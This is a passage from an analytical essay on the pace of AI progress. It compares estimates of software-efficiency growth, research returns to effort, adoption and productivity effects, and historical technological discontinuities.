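where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same methods, so that differences in software would not distort the result. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series and each with four models. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from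 compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The result depends heavily on k. The first two LLaMA families imply software progress of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

MIRI's much higher estimates come from a single set of lines through models of equal capability. MIRI measured a rate at each of several capability levels. The median was 16-fold, and an average with subjective weights was 60-fold. Such lines can also be steep because of where they start. If the first model to reach some level used a huge amount of compute to make up for weaker methods, the next models to reach that level will seem to show a sudden gain in efficiency, even if other developers had been using better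 methods all along.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed all of these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that software efficiency rises tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. That is 230 log percent a year, with a range of 69 to 391. His guess is higher than most estimates from pretraining data partly because it includes the later stages of training, which have little public compute data.

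Ho himself finds a tenfold yearly rate hard to explain. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold between them. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain that. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data.

Another part of the estimated software progress may depend on scale. The estimates so far mostly assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute and software improved together, so their effects are hard to separate, and some of the gains may exist only because compute grew. For instance, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased with scale. Epoch AI reports that the experiments behind that comparison imply software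 progress of 2.23-fold a year, or 80 log percent, at 10^23 operations. But the largest of those experiments used only about 10^18 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

### Whitfill's objection

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) identified a more serious problem with the 2024 estimate. Ho and colleagues had assumed that software quality depends only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. But some developers have better methods than others, and those methods may affect how much compute and data a developer chooses to use.

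In simplified form, the equation is

ln L = constant − β ln D − γt

where L is the loss, D is the amount of training data and t is the date. The rate of software progress is γ/β. Suppose that the loss falls by 4% a year with a fixed amount of data. If β is 0.04, a developer would need about 2.7 times as much data to get the same 4% reduction, so a year of software progress is worth a 2.7-fold increase in data. If β is really 0.37, a 4% reduction takes only 11% more data, and a year of software progress is worth far less.

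Both values of β in this example are real estimates. Ho and colleagues found about 0.04 by comparing existing models, whereas experiments that kept the algorithms fixed gave about 0.37. Whitfill therefore suggests, as a first approximation, that the 2024 study overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine. That would reduce the rate from 110 log percent a year (a tripling) to 12 log percent (a 13% increase), which is slower than the average for technologies in US patents.

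If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the equation attributes to data some of the progress that came from software, so its estimate of software progress is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with good methods feel less need for large datasets. In one of Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45 log percent a year, but the equation gave 16.5 when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

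Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper, but a ninefold overstatement seems unlikely. Whitfill notes that the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data. A comparison in Epoch AI's review also suggests faster progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, did much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge, though both used the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that this required software progress of twofold to fivefold a year, which adds up to at least 32-fold over those five years, whereas 13% a year would have added up to less than a doubling.

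Experiments avoid the bias because the experimenter decides how much compute each model gets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 63 log percent a year.

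That is well above 12 log percent, though below the usual threefold estimate. This figure may be too low for the industry as a whole, since it leaves out unpublished methods and later training. Patel and Han also think that many model improvements helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure. But they suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones.

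### Measuring capability on one scale

Estimates of software efficiency need a consistent measure of what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets one by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The number α controls how quickly the score changes as the gap between the two widens. If α is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

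Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 12% and the latest model scores 50%. If α is 2 for both benchmarks, each model is one unit above its predecessor, so the latest is two units above the oldest, even though they were not tested on the same benchmark. In the original study, Ho and colleagues fitted all of these numbers at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

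The index rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In a table from Epoch AI, GPT-3.5 (March 2022) scores 119 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 154.

On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Software progress of sixfold a year would account for about 0.30 of this. The other 0.25 would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is within the direct estimates of four- to fivefold.

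A gain of 0.55 units a year can't be compared directly with the growth rates for computing, but capability on this scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' formula converts 0.55 units a year to a 7.6-fold yearly increase in the time horizon, or 203 log percent. *METR Time Horizons* gives a more recent rate of about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024.

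A single overall score leaves out a lot about a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predict and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models show the reverse pattern. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included, and the study's collection leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Whether progress has sped up

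In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures. It fitted eight types of curve to the early data for each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated this. This is a better test than fitting curves to all the data, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

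The Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests had all accelerated. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, predicted these measures best. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. They started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

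OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML programming test, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the other three measures mainly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes reinforcement learning much easier, and developers have deliberately tried to improve their models there. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much, or at all.

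The date of the acceleration is uncertain too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put it in April 2024, when progress on its scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That was five months before the first reasoning models came out. When Ho and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's later test is stronger evidence because it used several measures and checked predictions.

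### Reports from the laboratories in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for a further acceleration inside Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test results, compute and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Ho and colleagues dated to April 2024, so this would be a second acceleration.

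The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up on this index at 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

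Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quoted a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

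Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit the following month. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. The two accounts are compatible if AI's contribution grew after Argon, or if AI helped sustain a rate of progress that would otherwise have slowed. But frequent releases are weak evidence of acceleration, since a company can divide the same improvement among more models. Kavukcuoglu also gave no measured rate, so the safety report remains the better evidence on Google's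 pace.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still considered compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

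These disclosures could affect outside estimates of software progress. If researchers had always overestimated Anthropic's compute by the same factor, their estimates of compute growth would still be right. But if the overestimate grew over time, they attributed some gains to compute that came from software, and software efficiency rose faster than they thought.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Kaplan's. It found that compute at the frontier had grown almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry had raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Part of the disagreement arises because the paper treats developers' private advantages separately from shared improvements, while Kaplan was writing about a company that benefits from both. Those private advantages made a difference of up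 to 61-fold in the compute needed for a given capability. Such large differences between developers also support the premise of Whitfill's objection.

### Comparison with computing's best decade

The cost of computation fell fastest between 1985 and 1995, at 74 log percent a year in Nordhaus's data. Software efficiency that triples each year grows at 110 log percent, or 1.5 times as fast. If it grows sixfold each year, the rate is 179 log percent, or 2.4 times as fast. After ten years, the gain would be about 1,600-fold at Nordhaus's rate, 59,000-fold at threefold a year and 60 million-fold at sixfold.

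The comparison is imperfect because Nordhaus measured dollars per calculation, while software efficiency measures the number of operations needed for a given capability. Operations have also become cheaper, so the dollar cost of reaching that capability falls faster than the number of operations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that computing hardware's performance per dollar has recently grown about 1.3-fold a year, or 26 log percent. The table adds these 26 log percent to each estimate of software progress.

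| Measure | Log percent per year, in operations | Log percent per year, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computation, 1985–95 | – | 74 |
| Language models to 2023, if the estimate is nine times too high | 12 | 38 |
| Image recognition, 2012–19 | 54 | 80 |
| Small-scale experiment on language models, 2019–25 | 63 | 89 |
| Language models, 2012–23 (threefold a year) | 110 | 136 |
| Recent language models (sixfold a year) | 179 | 205 |
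| Ho's best guess, including later training (tenfold a year) | 230 | 256 |

Measured in dollars, every estimate except the one with the full ninefold correction exceeds computing's best decade, two of them only narrowly. The adjustment is rough because it applies a recent hardware rate to earlier years too. It also counts better chips as AI progress, so AI's lead over computing partly comes from progress in computing.

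There is also a direct estimate of the price of using AI, as opposed to training it. For models that anyone can download, better algorithms reduced the cost of reaching a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming tests about threefold a year, and better hardware reduced it another 1.3-fold. Together, that is about 136 log percent a year. The rate varied greatly with the score that researchers chose as the target.

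The periods also differ in length. Nordhaus's best rate covers a full decade, and the threefold estimate covers eleven years. The sixfold estimate covers only the most recent models, and a short period can be unusually fast by chance. The fastest two or three years in the history of computing may well have exceeded 74 log percent. The threefold estimate is therefore a fairer comparison, though the sixfold one may better describe current progress.

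Developers can also train models specifically for the benchmarks that researchers use to measure them, so a model may score higher without getting much better at similar work in practice. Computer makers could design machines to do well on performance tests too, but Nordhaus's long series rests largely on arithmetic, where faster calculation is the whole purpose. Epoch AI considers training for benchmarks a reason to lower estimates of software progress, but only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. The measurement problem may be getting worse as models improve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

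AI has probably improved faster than computing did at its best, though by an unknown amount. The evidence is much stronger that AI has improved faster than most technologies. Even after the full correction, its dollar rate of 38 log percent is twice the average of 19 log percent for the technologies in US patents.

### AI before 2012

These estimates of software efficiency all start in 2012 or later, when the field was already more than 50 years old. The evidence for earlier years suggests a much slower pace. Training compute grew by 29 to 49 log percent a year up to 2010, about as fast as chips improved.

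Evidence on software from that period is thin. Grace's 2013 study of six areas found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as hardware did. If the same ratio held between AI software and training compute, effective compute grew by roughly 44 to 98 log percent a year. This range is only a rough guide, because some of Grace's areas were outside AI. For recent years, fourfold annual growth in compute and threefold annual growth in software efficiency give 249 log percent a year.

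By this estimate, AI before 2012 advanced faster than most technologies, but much of that progress came from improvements in the computers it ran on. It is harder to say whether AI's abilities improved at a similar rate, because there was no common scale for programs that played chess, recognised speech or proved theorems. A program built for one of these tasks usually could not attempt the others.

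## Whether the speed survives counting effort and practical use

AI companies have achieved their rapid progress by rapidly increasing spending, staff and computing power. Relative to this effort, progress does not look unusually fast, and it has probably been slower than it was for computer chips. People have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet, but its effect on economy-wide productivity is still small or hard to detect.

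### Research productivity and Moore's law

Economists define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it. If 100 researchers improve a product by 35% a year, and twenty years later the same 35% takes 200 researchers, research productivity has halved even though progress is as fast as before.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In their 2017 working paper, they assumed that chip density had grown at a steady 35 log percent a year since 1971, in line with Moore's law. They measured effort as the "effective number of researchers" that firms could have hired with their research budgets, dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers by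 the average income of male college graduates. This number grew by 6.8 log percent a year between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in chips fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending they counted as chip research. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects the company's growth, since Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Missing data on early research would make the fall look larger than it was. Ideas borrowed from other fields would make it look smaller, because they raise progress without adding to the industry's own effort.

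Falling research productivity is common in other fields too. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and 41-fold for the US economy as a whole since the 1930s. There are exceptions, though. The years of life saved per publication on cancer rose until the mid-1980s, then declined.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. Moore's law implies that a chip in 2014 held about three million times as many components as one in 1971, so doubling the number in 2014 meant adding about three million times as many components as doubling it in 1971. If 18 times as many researchers could do that, each was adding over 160,000 times as many components as a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are still the right measure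 for comparing AI with other technologies, because the claim about AI's speed is about rates of growth.

### The growth of AI research effort

AI research mainly takes people and computing power for experiments, and both have grown far faster than the chip industry's effort ever did. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, the number of employees grows each year by a factor of 2 at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind. These figures include sales and support staff, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

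Experiments use most of the computing power that laboratories devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to work such as trial runs, which did not directly produce a released model. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field.

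Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Much of this money goes to serving customers rather than to research. Of the roughly $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to computing for research and training and $2.7 billion to running models for users.

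If research effort triples each year, it grows 18-fold in a little over two and a half years, an increase that took the chip industry 43 years. Research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as the rate of progress per unit of research effort, must therefore have fallen very fast in AI. Three years of tripling multiply effort by 27, so even if the rate of progress doubled over those years, productivity would have fallen more than 13-fold.

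Measuring research effort by dividing spending by an average income also gives better-paid researchers more weight. A scientist who earns 50 times as much as the average graduate counts as 50 researchers. So when companies bid against each other for famous scientists, measured effort rises even if the number of scientists stays the same.

### What extra effort buys

Research productivity is awkward for comparing fields, because a new field with 50 researchers will nearly always beat an old one with 50,000. The return to research effort, r, allows a better comparison:

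r = growth rate of performance / growth rate of research effort

The return, r, is the number of times performance doubles each time effort doubles. For Moore's law, r is about 5 (35 log percent divided by 6.8).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same calculation for AI software. It measures the growth of effort as the average growth of the inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. A company trying to minimise its costs will shift money between researchers and computing until an extra dollar is equally productive on either, so its spending shows how much each input contributes. For example, salaries might take a third of the budget while staff numbers double each year (69 log percent), and computing might take the other two thirds while growing 3.3-fold (119 log percent). Effort would then grow by about 103 log percent, or 2.8-fold, a year.

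Outsiders don't know the actual shares, so the calculation assumes that effort triples each year. The usual estimate for pretraining is that software efficiency also triples each year, so r is about 1.

The *Online Appendix* to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) reports, for other fields, how much research productivity fell for each 1% of progress. If progress was steady, r is the reciprocal of that number.

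| Field | Return to research effort (r) |
|---|---|
| Chips, by number of components, 1971–2014 | about 5 |
| Semiconductor industry, by productivity, 1975–2011 | about 3 |
| US companies on the stock market, by sales | about 1 |
| US agriculture, by productivity, 1970–2007 | about 0.6 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | about 0.4 |
| AI software, if efficiency grows threefold a year | about 1 |
| AI software, if efficiency grows tenfold a year | about 2 |
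| AI software, if the threefold estimate is nine times too high | about 0.1 |

The three AI rows assume the same growth in effort, which is uncertain. If effort only doubled each year, the values in the first two would rise to about 1.6 and 3.3.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives somewhat higher figures. It cites an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The central value was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve problems like 3-SAT.

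Forethought's best guess for AI software today is between 1 and 4. This is higher than the image recognition figure mainly because it allows for improvements made after training and for new abilities that efficiency does not capture. But counting only researchers gives them credit for progress that depended on having more computers for experiments. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stops growing.

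The formula also assumes steady progress. If AI progress is still speeding up in response to earlier increases in effort, dividing its growth rate by that of effort understates the return. But AI systems now do some of the research, so effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, which would make the return lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

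Comparisons between fields are also difficult because r depends on the unit of performance. Halving the width of a chip's components lets four times as many fit, so measuring progress by width instead of by number of components would halve the growth rate and give a return of 2.5 for the same research. There is no natural way to decide whether doubling software efficiency is a bigger achievement than doubling chip density, so the exact ranking in the table deserves little trust.

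Measured in the usual units, AI falls short of chips under almost any plausible assumption. Even if software efficiency grew fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho's range, while effort tripled, r would be only 3.6. To reach an r of 5, AI would need something like tenfold yearly progress with effort growing only 1.6-fold. AI looks better than agriculture or the economy as a whole, and similar to the average company.

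The objection that AI companies bought their speed is largely correct, but their spending explains the speed without refuting it. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling the number of researchers in a single year may produce less than twice as many ideas, because people duplicate each other's work, and they expect this to matter less when growth is gradual. The chip industry had four decades to absorb an 18-fold increase in effort, whereas AI laboratories have absorbed enormous increases within a few years and still progressed about as fast as before, or faster.

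### How quickly people have adopted AI

Faster research matters more if many people use the results, and adoption has been quick. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2024), reports a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly 40% of respondents used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Adoption was about 20% for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and for personal computers three years after the first IBM PC.

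*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* put generative AI adoption at 55% in August 2025. At a similar stage, about 20% of people used personal computers and 30% used the internet.

Use has also grown quickly worldwide. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added.

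Electricity spread far more slowly. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

But these comparisons make AI's spread look more impressive than it was. A household that wanted electricity needed wiring and a power station nearby, and the first IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981. Someone trying a chatbot needs only a phone or computer, which they probably already own. AI spread quickly partly because the internet had spread first. The comparisons also depend on the starting date. Counting from 1977, when several companies began to sell ready-made home computers, would make the adoption of personal computers look even slower, and counting from the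 first public language models would make AI's adoption look slower too.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) point out that the share of people who use AI doesn't measure how much they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as an adopter, just like someone who bought a computer in 1984 and used it for hours a day. Based on the 2024 survey, workers used generative AI for only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI may even have spread more slowly than personal computers when measured by intensity of use. By August 2025, the share of working hours had risen rapidly from this low level to 5.7%.

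### From faster work to higher productivity

Studies of particular tasks find large benefits. Stanford HAI reports gains of 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output. But Quartz mentions a study in which AI made open-source programmers 19% slower, though they used tools from early 2025, which are much weaker than current ones.

In programming, a large gain at the task level can lead to a smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

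*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against one possible explanation, that the extra code was bad. The study followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the developers did not later undo a larger share of them.

A simpler explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The work per release falls by 23%, so the same team can make 30% more releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this gap, and it arises here even though all the extra code is good. If coding became infinitely fast, releases would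 still rise by only 56%.

The effect is even harder to see in figures for the whole economy. US productivity (output per hour of work) grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. But Quartz cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI added only 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Growth has not risen further since, and in the third quarter of 2026 output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026).

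Company leaders mostly report no effect either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Bick, Blandin and Deming are more optimistic. They estimate from workers' reports of time saved that AI could have raised US productivity by up to 1.3% in total since ChatGPT came out. That would be a substantial effect for less than three years. However, the estimate depends on workers judging their time savings correctly and using the time to produce more. Someone who finishes a report an hour early and goes home has benefited from AI without raising output per worker.

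The small measured effect of AI on productivity also leaves out some of the benefit to consumers. When a free chatbot helps a person understand a letter from their landlord, economic output barely changes. Researchers have asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the benefit implied by their answers is much larger than AI companies' revenue.

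### "AI as Normal Technology" and the case of electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this gap between research and practical use is to be expected. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Invention can be very fast without speeding up that last process. Companies have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In areas such as medicine, they also have to show that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

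The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in early tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A benchmark score would not have revealed these problems, which might have remained even if the tool had scored higher.

The common reply is that earlier technologies also took a long time to affect productivity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the shafts and belts that drove each machine. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By Nordhaus's figures,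 the cost of computation fell roughly 15,000-fold between 1975 and 1995, while US productivity grew slowly. Productivity growth then roughly doubled for about a decade.

This reply supports the speed claim because it shows that both technologies must be judged by the same kind of measure. Nordhaus measured the cost of a calculation, not the output of the offices that bought computers, so it would be unfair to compare his figures with AI's effect on national productivity. Computing would have looked like a failure in 1987 if researchers had judged it as critics judge AI today, even though it was one of the fastest-improving technologies in history.

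The reply is compatible with the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who use the history of electricity themselves. It can't show that a large productivity gain is coming, because a technology that will eventually transform the economy can look the same in its early years as one that never will. Customer payments are better evidence. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, as fast as the usual estimate of growth in software efficiency, which is hard to explain if the improvements exist only in tests. But investors still fund most of these companies' spending, and they are paying for expected future use.

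The delay could also be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's existing records, and this should speed up some of the work of adoption. It will help less with decisions that depend on trust or legal responsibility, such as whether a hospital lets a system diagnose patients without a doctor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that AI may get better at AI research, much of which computers can check, sooner than at the broader work that most of the economy depends on.

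## Whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones

Technologies can improve at the same average rate through a few large advances or many small ones. Suppose two technologies each improve a thousandfold in thirty years, one through three tenfold advances and the other through a hundred improvements of about 7% each. Both improve at 23 log percent a year, but progress in the first is much lumpier, meaning that more of the total comes from a few large advances.

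A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, so whether an advance counts as one depends on how fast the technology was already improving. A tenfold gain is worth 46 years of progress at 5 log percent a year, but only about two years at 110 log percent, the usual estimate for AI software. A fast-moving field can therefore make most of its progress in a few large steps without having any discontinuities.

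A large step doesn't require a genius, since several groups may be close to it at the same time. In 1919, for example, a number of crews were preparing to fly across the Atlantic. But the claim that geniuses drove progress is easier to believe if progress comes in a few large steps, because one person could hardly make most of ten thousand small improvements.

### Jumps in 38 historical trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for discontinuities in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the record had come. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, was rising by two units a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is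 95 years.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if the researchers judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to plainly break with it. The study found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, but only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. The explanations in the table mostly follow Grace, who is tentative about several.

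| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's wish to build a giant ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electrical signals replaced ships |
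| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within weeks |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted range and accepted poor accuracy |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft range passed a threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 | A valuable crossing and a new theory of design |
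| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 | New physics and a huge investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rocket range passed a threshold |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | A new class of materials |

Few of these jumps look like the work of a lone genius. The best candidate is the *Great Eastern*, which seems to have been built because the celebrated engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it did little for shipping. It ran at a loss for years, its cargo holds apparently never filled, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

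The missile's jump in speed was predictable. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, like a thrown stone, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it begins its unpowered flight at around 7,000 knots or more. Aircraft in the 1950s were far slower. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have worked out that the first missile with enough range would break the speed record by a huge margin.

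Nuclear weapons are the strongest case of a leap. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. Many of the project's technical advances would have produced no explosion on their own, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. The work of many people therefore appears in the record as one jump.

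The size of a discontinuity also depends on the earlier trend that researchers assume. AI Impacts usually assumed linear or exponential progress, but the size of British warships grew along a curve that seemed to be heading for infinity in the late 1860s. If ships in general followed that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend.

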